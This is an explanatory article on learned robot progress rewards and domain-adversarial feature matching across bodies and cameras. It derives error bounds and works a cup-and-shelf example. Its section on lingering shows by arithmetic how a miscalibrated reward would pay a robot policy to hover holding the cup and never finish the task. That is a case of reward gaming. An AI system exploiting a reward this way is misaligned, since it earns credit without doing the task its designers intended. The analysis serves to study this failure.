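# Why matching feature distributions across robot bodies and cameras does not guarantee a shared measure of task progress

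## What does it mean for a reward to track task progress across bodies and cameras?

A reward function scores what a robot has just done, and the robot learns by trying to get high scores. Engineers can write these functions by hand, but many researchers now train them from video, including video of people and of other robots, so that a robot can practise a task for which nobody has written one. The trained reward should measure the same thing in every video. A cup halfway to a shelf should count as halfway whether fingers or a metal gripper holds it, and whether the camera sits on a person's head or on a tripod. Robot learning supplies the rewards, and domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another, supplies much of the theory about when a measure carries over.

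### Rewards, and why people learn them from video

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each moment the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where a discount factor makes later rewards count for less (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Learning from Observation*). The reward is the agent's only instruction, so a policy that earns a high reward has done the task only if the reward measures how well the task is done.

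The simplest reward is 1 when the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that this reward does not show whether an action moved the task forward, changed nothing or undid earlier work. In long tasks, successes are rare, and the robot makes many decisions before it gets any feedback. A reward that rises with progress gives the robot feedback to learn from before the task is complete.

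In a simulator, a program can look up where the cup is and compute progress directly. On a real table there are usually only camera images, so researchers fit the reward to examples. Robot examples are expensive because they require physical platforms, repeated runs, scene setup and people to steer the robot by remote control (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation*). Video of people doing everyday tasks is far easier to collect. It contains no motor commands and does not fully reveal the forces involved, but a reward doesn't need either. Burnwal and colleagues note that when demonstrations don't include actions, the demonstrator no longer has to share the learner's body, dynamics or viewpoint. The robot finds its own actions by practice, and the video is needed only to score them.

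### From a frame to a number

Most of these rewards start with an encoder, a neural network that turns a video frame into a list of numbers called the frame's features, written Z.

One way to get a reward from features is to measure how close they are to a goal. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *XIRL*, trained an encoder φ on videos of several different agents doing the same task. They averaged the features of the last frame of every video to obtain a goal point g, and then rewarded a learning agent in state s with

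r(s) = −(1/κ) · ‖φ(s) − g‖²

where κ is a scaling constant. A frame whose features lie far from the goal earns a large negative reward, and a frame near the goal earns almost zero. The features of a single goal image can take the place of the average. The formula measures distance and nothing else, so the reward follows progress only if the encoder brings frames closer to the goal as the task advances.

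The alternative is a progress predictor, which outputs a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the task is complete. The model in *Event2Reward* (2026) takes an instruction, an image of the start, the last few frames and, optionally, a picture of the finished task. During practice, the robot's reward is roughly the change in this score from one moment to the next, so it loses reward when the score falls. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a predictor on more than a million recordings, which cover 21 robot bodies and include human video.

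### Progress is not elapsed time

Task progress, written Y, is how far the task has advanced in a given frame. The state of the world determines Y, such as where the cup is and whether anything is holding it. Wang and colleagues distinguish progress from reward, which guides learning, and from value, which estimates future reward or the chance of reaching the goal. They also warn against confusing progress with time. A pause takes time without advancing the task, and a robot that recovers from a mistake may have to undo earlier steps.

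The warning matters because time is the easiest label to obtain. Liang and colleagues label frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames as t/T, so the middle frame counts as half done whatever it shows. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting problem for a robot that folds T-shirts. Flattening the shirt takes longer in some recordings than in others, so the same fully flattened shirt can receive any label from 0.2 to 0.8. To fix this, they had annotators mark the stages of the task and gave each boundary between stages the same value in every recording.

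A single frame does not always determine progress. Zhang and colleagues observe that when a robot has to move several objects, the first pick and the second can look nearly identical, even though more of the task is complete at the second. Including recent frames helps if they go back far enough.

### Bodies, cameras and domains

An embodiment is the body that acts, including its shape, joints, gripper or hand, and the way it moves. Zakka and colleagues give the example of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand is likely to scoop up all five, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one by one. Both finish the task, but they pass through different states and take different amounts of time. In a simulated sweeping task that Zakka and colleagues built, the gripper-shaped agent took on average more than twice as much time as a long stick that could push all the debris at once.

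A domain, written D, is one combination of embodiment, camera and scene, so filming the same robot from a second angle creates a second domain. Statistically, a domain is a joint distribution over frames and progress, which gives the probability of each frame occurring with each level of progress. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) defines domains this way for classifiers, with image class in place of progress. The source domain has known labels, and the target domain is where the model has to work without them. In robot learning, the source might be human video with progress labels, and the target might be video from the robot's own camera.

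The reward should be a single increasing function r of task progress, so that a frame at progress Y receives the reward r(Y) in every domain. Frames at equal progress then receive equal rewards whatever body or camera appears, and frames at different progress receive different rewards. Neither requirement is enough alone. A reward of zero for every frame meets the first requirement but teaches the robot nothing. A reward with a separate scale for each body can rank the frames within every video correctly and still give 0.5 to a person carrying the cup and 0.2 to a robot that has got just as far.

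### A cup, a shelf and two bodies

Suppose that a person and a robot each put a cup on a shelf. Every frame belongs to one of the task's three stages. The person grasps the cup quickly and carries it carefully, while the robot spends most of its time lining up its gripper.

| Stage | Share of the person's frames | Share of the robot's frames |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the cup | 20% | 60% |
| Carrying it | 60% | 30% |
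| Cup placed on the shelf | 20% | 10% |

Each column of percentages is a progress distribution, the share of a domain's frames at each level of progress. It depends on the recordings as well as on the body. For example, trimming the end of the person's videos changes the person's progress distribution without changing how the person moves. Chen and colleagues compute nearly the same quantity by taking the fraction of each recording that falls in each stage and averaging it over recordings. Time is also a poor label for progress. If every video follows its domain's proportions, the moment when the cup leaves the table gets the label 0.2 in the person's videos and 0.6 in the robot's.

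When the progress distribution differs between domains, there is label shift. The term comes from classification, where the label is a class. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift*, give the example of motorbikes, which are more common in Taipei than in Tokyo. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use the term more strictly, for cases where the share of each label changes but the inputs with a given label keep the same distribution. That second condition fails for a hand and a gripper, because frames of them carrying an object look quite different, so the looser sense is the useful one for video of different bodies.

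Conditional shift is a difference between domains in how features relate to progress. For example, an encoder might keep only one feature, the height of the hand or gripper above the table. The person reaches along the table and then lifts the cup, while the robot reaches down from above, so its gripper is high for much of the reaching stage. A large value therefore corresponds to carrying in the person's videos but often to reaching in the robot's. Retiming the robot's videos to match the person's 20, 60 and 20 percent would remove the label shift but not the conditional shift.

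Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, use "conditional shift" for a change in what the inputs of a given class look like. Liu and colleagues use the term the same way, and they use "concept shift" for the reverse, in which the same input has a different label. Their example is a tomato, which counts as a vegetable in one country and a fruit in another. The height feature undergoes both shifts, because reaching frames have different heights in the two domains and the same height implies different stages.

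### How far apart are the two distributions?

Total variation distance measures the gap as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. In the cup example, an event is any set of stages. The probability of reaching is 0.2 for the person and 0.6 for the robot, a difference of 0.4. The difference is 0.3 for carrying and 0.1 for placed. Combining stages doesn't produce a larger difference. For example, the probability of "carrying or placed" is 0.8 for the person and 0.4 for the robot, which is also a difference of 0.4. The distance between the two progress distributions is therefore 0.4. Half the sum of the three single-stage differences, (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1)/2, gives the same answer.

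To match the person's proportions, 40 of every 100 robot frames would have to move out of the reaching stage, 30 into carrying and 10 into placed. The number also measures how well the stage predicts the body. Suppose a frame is equally likely to come from either domain, and someone guesses the domain from the stage alone. The best strategy is to answer "robot" for reaching and "person" for the other two stages, which is right 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for blind guessing.

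Total variation distance also applies to distributions of features. Zhao and colleagues use a variant that considers only the events that some classifier in a chosen family can pick out. If the family contains every possible classifier, the variant equals the total variation distance. Theorists use such distances to bound the errors of a predictor that must work in two domains.

### Three things that "invariant features" can mean

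Researchers describe features as invariant in several senses. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, list five families of methods, each with its own notion of invariance, and remark that these notions often contradict one another. Three of them concern the link between features and progress across bodies:

- **Z has the same distribution in every domain:** P_S(Z) = P_T(Z), where S is the source and T the target. The comparison takes all frames of a domain together, regardless of stage. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, call this property marginal invariance, and training features towards it is marginal matching.
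- **Z has the same distribution at each level of progress:** P_S(Z | Y) = P_T(Z | Y). The comparison sets reaching frames against reaching frames and carrying frames against carrying frames. This is conditional invariance.
- **Z implies the same progress everywhere:** P_S(Y | Z) = P_T(Y | Z). Anyone who knows the features of a frame can draw the same conclusion about its stage without knowing which body produced it.

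In the cup task, a few simple features show how these properties differ. Let Z be 1 when a hand or gripper holds the cup and 0 otherwise, and suppose the encoder always computes it correctly. For both bodies, Z is then 1 in every carrying frame and 0 in every reaching or placed frame, so it is conditionally invariant. Its overall distribution still differs, because Z is 1 in 60 percent of the person's frames and 30 percent of the robot's. Z also does not imply the same progress for both bodies. Of 100 frames of the person, Z is 0 in 40, of which 20 are reaching and 20 are placed. Of 100 frames of the robot, Z is 0 in 70, of which 60 are reaching and 10 are placed. When Z is 0, the probability of reaching is therefore 1/2 for the person and 6/7 for the robot.

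A feature with the same value for every frame has the same distribution in both domains, overall and at each stage. It carries no information about progress, so the best guess about a frame's stage depends only on how common each stage is in that domain. The chance that a frame shows reaching is therefore 20 percent for the person and 60 percent for the robot.

Now let Z record both the stage and the body, so that "carrying, with fingers" and "carrying, with a gripper" are separate values. Each value implies exactly one stage, regardless of domain. But the two domains share no values, so the total variation distance between their features is 1, both overall and within each stage. Engineers who train an encoder adversarially, against a second network that guesses the domain from the features, try to reduce the overall distance to zero.

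## How are features matched across domains, and why was this expected to make rewards transfer?

Adversarial training adds one network to the usual encoder and predictor. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced a simple way to train all three together, and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) set out the theory behind it. The papers applied the method to image recognition and product reviews, but it needs few changes to predict task progress.

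### Three networks and a reversed gradient

Suppose that the source is video of people with progress labels, and the target is robot video without them. The three networks have different jobs:

- **Encoder:** turns each frame, from either domain, into features Z.
- **Task head:** predicts progress from Z. Only the person's frames have labels, so its loss, L_task, depends on those frames alone.
- **Domain discriminator:** predicts from Z whether a frame came from the person or the robot. Its loss, L_domain, uses frames from both domains. It needs no progress labels, because engineers know where each video came from.

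Training adjusts the task head to reduce L_task and the discriminator to reduce L_domain. It adjusts the encoder to reduce

L_task − λ · L_domain

The minus sign makes the training adversarial. Training pushes the encoder towards features that predict progress well and the domain poorly, and λ controls the strength of the second objective.

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to find how a small change in each weight would affect it. Ganin and Lempitsky placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. Training therefore improves the discriminator as usual while pushing the encoder to increase the discriminator's loss, and standard training software can handle the whole system.

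For example, suppose increasing one encoder weight raises L_task at a rate of 0.3 and L_domain at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so training lowers the weight and the progress predictions improve. With λ = 1, the gradient is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training raises the weight, which hides the domain better but makes the progress predictions worse.

If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the discriminator can do no better than chance. Engineers then discard the discriminator and use the encoder and task head on the robot's frames.

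Ganin and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The target domain was the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network classified the source points accurately but misclassified some target points. An adversarially trained network of the same size classified both domains perfectly. Each crescent had 150 points in both domains, so there was no label shift.

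### Measuring the gap in other ways

A discriminator's error rate can also be used to estimate the distance between domains. If the error rate on new frames is ε, Ganin and colleagues compute the distance as 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the discriminator is at chance and 2 when it is always right. In the cup example, guessing the body from the stage alone has an error rate of 0.3, so the distance is 0.8, twice the total variation distance between the two progress distributions.

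Maximum mean discrepancy compares averages and needs no discriminator. The simplest version penalises the distance between the average feature vectors of the person's frames and the robot's frames. Different distributions can have the same average, so the method uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are. Comparing these scores within and between domains is equivalent to comparing averages over a much larger set of features. With a suitable kernel, the discrepancy is zero only when the distributions are identical.

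Optimal transport treats each distribution as a pile of earth and finds the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. This minimum is the Wasserstein distance. It shrinks as the piles move closer together, even before they overlap, whereas a perfect discriminator would classify every sample correctly until the piles overlapped. In *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate this distance with a network called a critic. They train the critic to score source features higher than target features, with a penalty that limits how sharply the scores can change, and they train the encoder to reduce the difference in scores.

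All of these methods perform marginal matching, because none of them uses the progress of the robot's frames, which is unknown.

### The bound that justified the recipe

The case for matching rests on a theorem about classifiers. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) proved a first version, and *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) refined it. The theorem covers questions with two possible answers, such as "Has the cup left the table?", so it applies directly to a simple measure of progress.

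Let h be a predictor that takes features and answers the question, chosen from some family of predictors. Its error rate is ε_S(h) in the source and ε_T(h) in the target. Let h\* be the predictor in the family with the smallest joint error, which is its source error plus its target error, and call that smallest joint error λ\*. Despite the similar symbol, λ\* has nothing to do with the training weight λ. Finally, any two predictors in the family disagree on some share of the frames in each domain. Let d be the largest difference between those two shares, over all pairs of predictors. Apart from a term for the finite number of samples, the bound is

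ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d + λ\*

The proof has three steps:

1. On a robot frame, h can be wrong only if h\* is also wrong or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h\*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target.
2. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement in the target is at most d higher than in the source.
3. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is therefore at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*).

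Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + d + ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*), and the last two terms are λ\*.

The distance d is never larger than the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, so perfect matching makes d zero. Suppose a predictor is wrong on 5 percent of the person's frames, d is 0.10 and λ\* is 0.02. The bound then guarantees an error of at most 17 percent on the robot's frames. If matching reduced d to zero without changing the other terms, this maximum would fall to 7 percent. A reward computed from those predictions would then be nearly as accurate for the robot as for the person, without any progress labels for the robot.

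Adversarial training addresses the first two terms. Training the task head reduces the source error, and the reversed gradient reduces the distance. A weak discriminator may miss differences that matter to the task head, so Ganin and colleagues require the discriminator's family of functions to include the task head's.

In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues tested whether the first two terms predict target error. They trained classifiers to label words by part of speech, using 100 labelled sentences of financial news, and tested them on biomedical abstracts. They compared three sets of features: the original three million, 200 random combinations of these, and 200 combinations produced by structural correspondence learning, which describes features by how often they occur alongside "pivot" features that are frequent in both kinds of text.

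| Features | Training loss on financial text | Estimated distance between domains (maximum 2) | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The original features fit the source almost perfectly but made the two domains easy to tell apart. The random combinations brought the domains close together but lost much of the information about grammar. The third set did well on both measures and had the lowest target error. Three sets of features on one task are limited evidence, but the pattern agreed with the theory and suggested an algorithm that would directly minimise both source error and the difference between domains.

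### The third term

The joint error λ\* is small when one predictor works well in both domains. Ben-David and colleagues warn that when it is large, training on the source alone can't be expected to produce a good target predictor. In their 2006 paper, they assumed that λ\* would be small for reasonable features. They knew that one could construct counterexamples, but believed that these did not occur in realistic problems if the family of predictors was rich enough, because the correct labels usually follow a similarly simple rule in both domains.

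That assumption is sensible for features chosen in advance, and the 2006 theorem applies explicitly to a fixed set of features. Adversarial training changes the features at every step. The bound still holds for the resulting features, but λ\* is now the joint error of the best predictor on those features, and it may be much larger than at the start. In the example with 5 percent source error, suppose matching reduced d from 0.10 to zero but raised λ\* from 0.02 to 0.50. The bound on the error would rise from 17 percent to 55 percent, which is higher than the error rate of tossing a coin. Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which perfect matching raises the joint error from zero.

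*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) explains why the distance and the joint error tend to move in opposite directions. Richer features allow more predictors. The distance is a maximum over predictors, so it can only rise, while the joint error is a minimum over them, so it can only fall. Discarding information therefore tends to reduce the distance, which is the second term of the bound, but increase the joint error, which is the third. Whether this helps overall depends on what the encoder discards. Losing the colour of the gripper does no harm, but losing the height of the cup may make it impossible to tell reaching from carrying.

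Measurements on image classifiers suggest that adversarial training to match features across domains can make those features less useful for classification. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports an earlier finding that the lowest combined error one classifier could achieve across both domains was much higher with adversarially trained features than with those of a standard pretrained image network. In *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) also found, unexpectedly, that adversarial training made features less useful for separating classes.

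Engineers usually can't see the joint error λ\* growing, because estimating it requires at least some target labels, and the method exists for cases where there are none. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes this need for labels. During training, engineers can watch the source error fall and the discriminator's accuracy approach chance while the joint error grows. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) likewise notes that removing information about the domain can introduce an error that nobody can observe.

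### Third-person imitation learning

In *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) brought adversarial feature matching into reward learning. They wanted an agent to learn from images of a teacher filmed from a different viewpoint, without being told which of the teacher's states corresponded to its own.

The approach builds on an earlier method by Ho and Ermon for agents that share the expert's environment and viewpoint. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent earns more reward when the classifier rates its behaviour as more like the expert's. The method fails when the two environments look different, because the classifier can tell them apart by camera angle or background, and nothing the agent does will change that classification.

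Stadie and colleagues split the classifier into an encoder and a behaviour classifier that works on the encoder's features. They required the mutual information between the features and the domain to be zero. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. It is zero only when the features have the same distribution in both domains, so the constraint requires exact marginal matching. This constraint also conflicts with recognising expertise if experts appear in only one domain.

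An exact constraint is hard to impose on a neural network, so they used a penalty instead. A domain discriminator received the features, and a gradient reversal layer passed the discriminator's gradient back to the encoder, reversed and weighted by λ. They also recorded good and bad behaviour in the teacher's environment, so the behaviour classifier would have examples of each with the same appearance.

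A single image often doesn't show whether the agent is acting well, because an agent far from its target may have a bad policy or may just have started far away. The behaviour classifier therefore received features from two frames, at times t and t + 4, while the discriminator received only those from time t.

Training alternated between two stages. In the first, the networks learned from a mixture of teacher recordings and the agent's latest attempts. In the second, the agent practised, and its reward at each moment was the probability that the behaviour classifier gave to "expert" for that pair of frames. Trust region policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used this reward to improve the policy. The reward measured how expert the behaviour looked, which is related to task progress but not the same.

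They ran three tasks in a physics simulator, using images of 50 by 50 pixels:

| Task | Differences between teacher and agent |
|---|---|
| Point mass moves to a target | Camera angle, by about 40 degrees; colour of the target |
| Two-jointed arm reaches a target | Camera angle, by about 40 degrees; length of the arm; colour of the target |
| Balancing a pendulum | Colour of the pendulum |

The agent learned a reasonable policy in all three tasks, although training was unstable at first. The penalty was essential to good performance in every task, while the second frame helped only slightly. For comparison, one agent was trained on the true reward and another on demonstrations from its own viewpoint. The latter did better than third-person imitation, as expected, but not by much. A policy trained from the teacher's viewpoint failed badly in the agent's environment.

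The results depended on λ. When it was too low, learning was slower and the features still revealed the domain, and when it was too high, the encoder lost information so quickly that the behaviour classifier could not produce an accurate reward. The method also failed on the pendulum task when the camera angle changed. Stadie and colleagues attributed this to the task having no target point, which left too little information in the invariant features. They reported results for this task only with a colour change.

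The experiments tested policies trained on the learned reward, so they are direct evidence that such a reward can work across viewpoints. They provide little evidence that it can work across bodies, because the only physical difference was arm length. Burnwal and colleagues note that the method relies on simple tasks and small differences between domains.

Kim and colleagues later tested the 2017 algorithm on pairs of simulated bodies with different joints and dynamics. When a two-legged walker was the expert and a cheetah-like runner was the learner, the algorithm achieved an average return of 1.4, compared with 4.5 for their method. On the other five pairs of running and hopping bodies, it never scored above 0.02, while their method scored between 1.0 and 2.8. The 2017 algorithm is now mainly of historical interest, but its central idea is still used.

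### Where feature matching is used now

Burnwal and colleagues' 2025 survey of learning from observation describes two main routes to third-person imitation. One translates the expert's states into the imitator's domain, and the other learns features that are the same in both. The survey's table marks ten of 29 algorithms as able to learn from a third-person view, and its discussion of invariant features covers four of those ten. Two of the four, including the 2017 method, limit how much information the features carry about the domain. The other two learn from timing or from synchronised views. Invariant features are a standard approach, but marginal matching is only one way to get them.

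Kim and colleagues recently built a reward using matched features. Critics match the features of single frames and of four-frame sequences, while additional networks reconstruct the original images so that the encoder can't discard everything. A classifier then estimates how expert the last four frames look (a), and a second predictor estimates how far through an expert's recording the current frame would fall (b), on a scale from 0.5 at the start to 1 at the end. The reward is −log(1 − ab). If a is 0.9, the reward is about 0.6 when b is 0.5 and 2.3 when b is 1.

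This is close to a progress reward, although its labels come from elapsed time. The labels exist only in the source domain, so the reward depends on the matched features to carry them over to the new body. The method also used reconstruction and time labels, so its strong results don't isolate the effect of matching. In two of the tasks, removing the time labels lowered performance, and matching sequences alone failed to adapt the agent.

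Researchers also use the recipe to train policies directly, without a reward. *In-N-On* (2025) reports that a small network correctly identified the source of every held-out example from the internal features of a policy trained on human and robot data, so the researchers added a gradient reversal layer. *MotionTrans* (2025) reports an early trial of a similar classifier, which the researchers trained on images with new backgrounds to stop it from relying on objects that appeared in only one data set. In *AdvDex* (2026), the discriminator has to distinguish between human sensor gloves, robot hands and grippers, and it is used only during training.

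## Why does matching force errors when bodies spend their time at different stages?

If an encoder matches the feature distributions perfectly, any predictor that uses only those features must predict the same mix of stages for the person and the robot. In the cup example, the person spends 20 percent of frames reaching and the robot spends 60 percent, so the predicted mix must be wrong for at least one of them. A short proof gives the smallest total error such a predictor can make.

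### A floor under the joint error

Let h be the predictor and Ŷ = h(Z) the stage it reports. The subscripts S and T stand for the source (the person) and the target (the robot), and TV stands for total variation distance. The proof has three steps:

1. The reports can't differ between domains by more than the features do. The predictor reports "carrying" exactly when Z falls in a certain region of feature space, so every event about the reports is also an event about the features. Therefore TV(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ TV(Z_S, Z_T), and if the features match perfectly, so do the reports.
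2. Wrong proportions require wrong frames. If 60 percent of frames show reaching and the predictor reports reaching for only 20 percent, it must have misread at least 40 percent of the frames. The same reasoning works for any set of stages, so within each domain TV(Y, Ŷ) is at most the error rate ε.
3. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The detour from Y_S to Y_T by way of Ŷ_S and Ŷ_T has a length of at most ε_S + TV(Z_S, Z_T) + ε_T.

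Rearranging gives

ε_S + ε_T ≥ TV(Y_S, Y_T) − TV(Z_S, Z_T)

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this inequality for labels with two possible values. In their fairness setting, the two domains are groups of people, and the features must not reveal which group a person belongs to. Applying the second step to sets of stages extends the result to any number of stages. The proof holds for any network, training algorithm and amount of data.

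The progress distributions in the cup example are 0.40 apart. With perfectly matched features, the two error rates add up to at least 40 percent, so at least one is 20 percent or more. The robot's error rate is likely to be higher, because only the person's frames have labels. If a predictor is wrong on 5 percent of the person's frames, it must be wrong on at least 35 percent of the robot's.

Imperfect matching reduces the lower bound on the joint error. If the feature distributions are 0.10 apart, the joint error is at least 0.30, and the bound reaches zero only when they are at least 0.40 apart. At a distance of 0.40, the best possible discriminator identifies the body 70 percent of the time, the same rate as guessing the body from the stage alone. If the stage can be predicted correctly from the features for both bodies, then the body can also be identified from them at least 70 percent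 of the time. If training reduces even the best discriminator to 50 percent, the features have lost some information about the stage.

The same limit applies to λ\*, the joint-error term in the upper bound that justified feature matching. For the question "Has the cup left the table?", the share of frames where the answer is yes also differs by 0.40 between the person and the robot, so perfect matching makes λ\* at least 0.40. The bound then can't guarantee an error below 40 percent on the robot's frames, however accurate the predictor is on the person's.

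Engineers could miss these errors if they test on pooled data. Suppose robot video supplies 5 percent of the frames, and the predictor misreads 40 percent of the robot frames but none of the human ones. The pooled error rate is only 2 percent. Zhao and Gordon warn of the same effect in fairness research, where a low overall error can hide a large error on a minority group.

### The Jensen–Shannon version

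Zhao and colleagues published a related bound in their 2019 paper on domain adaptation. The bound uses Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a fair coin toss decides which of two distributions a sample is drawn from, the divergence is the amount of information, in bits, that the sample gives about the toss. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Its square root, d_JS, obeys the triangle inequality.

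Their Theorem 4.3 covers two classes. If d_JS is at least as large between the label distributions as between the feature distributions, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · (d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T))²

The proof follows the same route as the elementary one. The predictor computes its report from the features, so the report can't contain more information about the coin than the features do. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality, and it gives d_JS(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T). Within each domain, a result known as Lin's lemma states that Jensen–Shannon divergence is never larger than total variation distance, which in turn is at most the error rate. Hence d_JS(Y, Ŷ) ≤ √ε. The triangle inequality then gives

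d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d_JS(Z_S, Z_T) + √ε_S + √ε_T

The sum of the two square roots is at most √(2(ε_S + ε_T)). Substituting this and squaring both sides produces the theorem.

To apply this bound to the cup example, we can merge carrying and placed into one class, "moved", which contains 80 percent of the person's frames and 40 percent of the robot's. The two class distributions diverge by about 0.125 bits, so with perfectly matched features the joint error is at least half of that, or about 0.06.

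The elementary proof gave 0.40 for the same task. The two results don't conflict, because both are lower bounds and the smaller one is weaker. Here 0.40 is the true minimum. A predictor could correctly label every frame of the person and all the robot's carrying and placed frames. Of every 100 robot frames, it would mislabel 40 reaching frames, 30 as carrying and 10 as placed. Its labels for both bodies would then be 20 percent reaching, 60 percent carrying and 20 percent placed.

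For this predictor, two steps in the proof of Theorem 4.3 account for the whole gap:

- The final step is exact only when the two domains have equal error rates. When all the errors fall on the robot, it halves the bound. Without it, the floor on the robot's error would be about 0.125.
- Lin's lemma replaces a total variation distance of 0.40 with a divergence of 0.125. Jensen–Shannon divergence is much smaller than total variation distance when two distributions overlap heavily.

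Merging the stages does not weaken the bound in this case. Carrying frames outnumber placed frames three to one for both bodies, so distinguishing the two stages gives no further information about which body a frame came from. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended the theorem to any number of classes, and their version gives the same 0.06 for the three separate stages. They also proved that the bound applies when the discriminator receives the predictor's output together with the features.

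Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. Of the three bounds that Zhao and Gordon compare, including one based on Hellinger distance, the one based on total variation is the strongest when features match perfectly.

### Separate encoders do not help

Engineers might want separate encoders for a hand and a gripper because the two look so different. Zhao and colleagues prove as a corollary that the same bound holds in that case. The proof uses only the distribution of features that reaches the shared predictor, so how each frame was encoded doesn't matter.

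A second predictor, used only for the robot, could avoid these errors if the encoder kept the robot's frames in order of progress. It could learn that a feature value meaning "carrying" for the person means "reaching" for the robot. But learning that would require progress labels for the robot, which the engineers don't have.

### Which frames the predictor misreads

The floor gives the minimum error but doesn't identify which frames are wrong. Suppose the features match perfectly, the predictor is right about every frame of the person, and the encoder keeps each body's frames in order of progress. Then the least advanced fifth of the robot's frames share features with the person's reaching frames, the next three fifths with the carrying frames, and the last fifth with the placed frames.

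| Robot frames, per 100, in order of progress | True stage | Reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 | Reaching | Reaching |
| Next 40 | Reaching | Carrying |
| Next 20 | Carrying | Carrying |
| Next 10 | Carrying | Placed |
| Last 10 | Placed | Placed |

Half of the robot's frames get the wrong stage, and the reported stage is always too advanced. The error exceeds the 40 percent minimum because the frames must stay in order. The 40 percent solution breaks that order by reporting some reaching frames as placed and all the carrying frames, which are further along, as carrying.

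If the robot's frames were labeled and the person's were not, the same matching would err in the other direction and underestimate progress in half of the person's frames.

### What a policy could gain by lingering

Suppose reaching scores 0, carrying 0.5 and placed 1, and the robot receives the score as its reward at every step. In the order-preserving case, the robot gets 0.5 per step while its gripper hovers late in the reaching stage, before it has touched the cup. Picking up the cup doesn't immediately increase the reward. Near the shelf, the robot gets 1 per step, the full reward for finishing, while it is still holding the cup.

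If the robot has 50 steps left, holding the cup near the shelf earns 50 points. Placing it also earns 50 if the episode continues, so the reward is no higher for letting go. If the episode ends when the cup reaches the shelf, the robot loses the remaining points by placing it, and the policy with the highest reward never finishes the task.

Rewarding changes in the score would remove the reward for waiting, but the rewards would still come at the wrong moments. The robot would receive the first half-point before the grasp and the second before the release, leaving no reward for putting the cup down.

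These calculations assume the encoder stays fixed while the robot practises. If engineers keep matching features during practice, perfect matching gives the robot's frames the same distribution of scores as the person's, whatever the robot does. The person's average score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, so the robot's average is also 0.5, whether it places the cup every time or never touches it. The reward can still favour some of the robot's current frames over others, but engineers can't use its average to tell a good policy from a bad one.

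All of this follows from arithmetic, not from robot experiments. Real encoders match features imperfectly, and a policy might not find the frames that receive too much reward.

### Progress on a continuous scale

An error rate counts all mistakes equally, but predicting 0.5 when the true progress is 0.4 is less serious than predicting 1 when it is 0. The Wasserstein-1 distance therefore suits a continuous progress score better than total variation does. It measures the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other.

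*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) proves the corresponding result that if a predictor's outputs have the same distribution in two groups, its mean absolute errors in the two groups add up to at least the Wasserstein-1 distance between their distributions of true values. Within each group, moving each true value to its own prediction turns the distribution of true values into the distribution of predictions, and the average distance moved is the mean absolute error. The Wasserstein-1 distance between those two distributions is the smallest average distance that could achieve this, so it can't exceed the mean absolute error. Because both groups have the same distribution of predictions, the triangle inequality again gives the bound.

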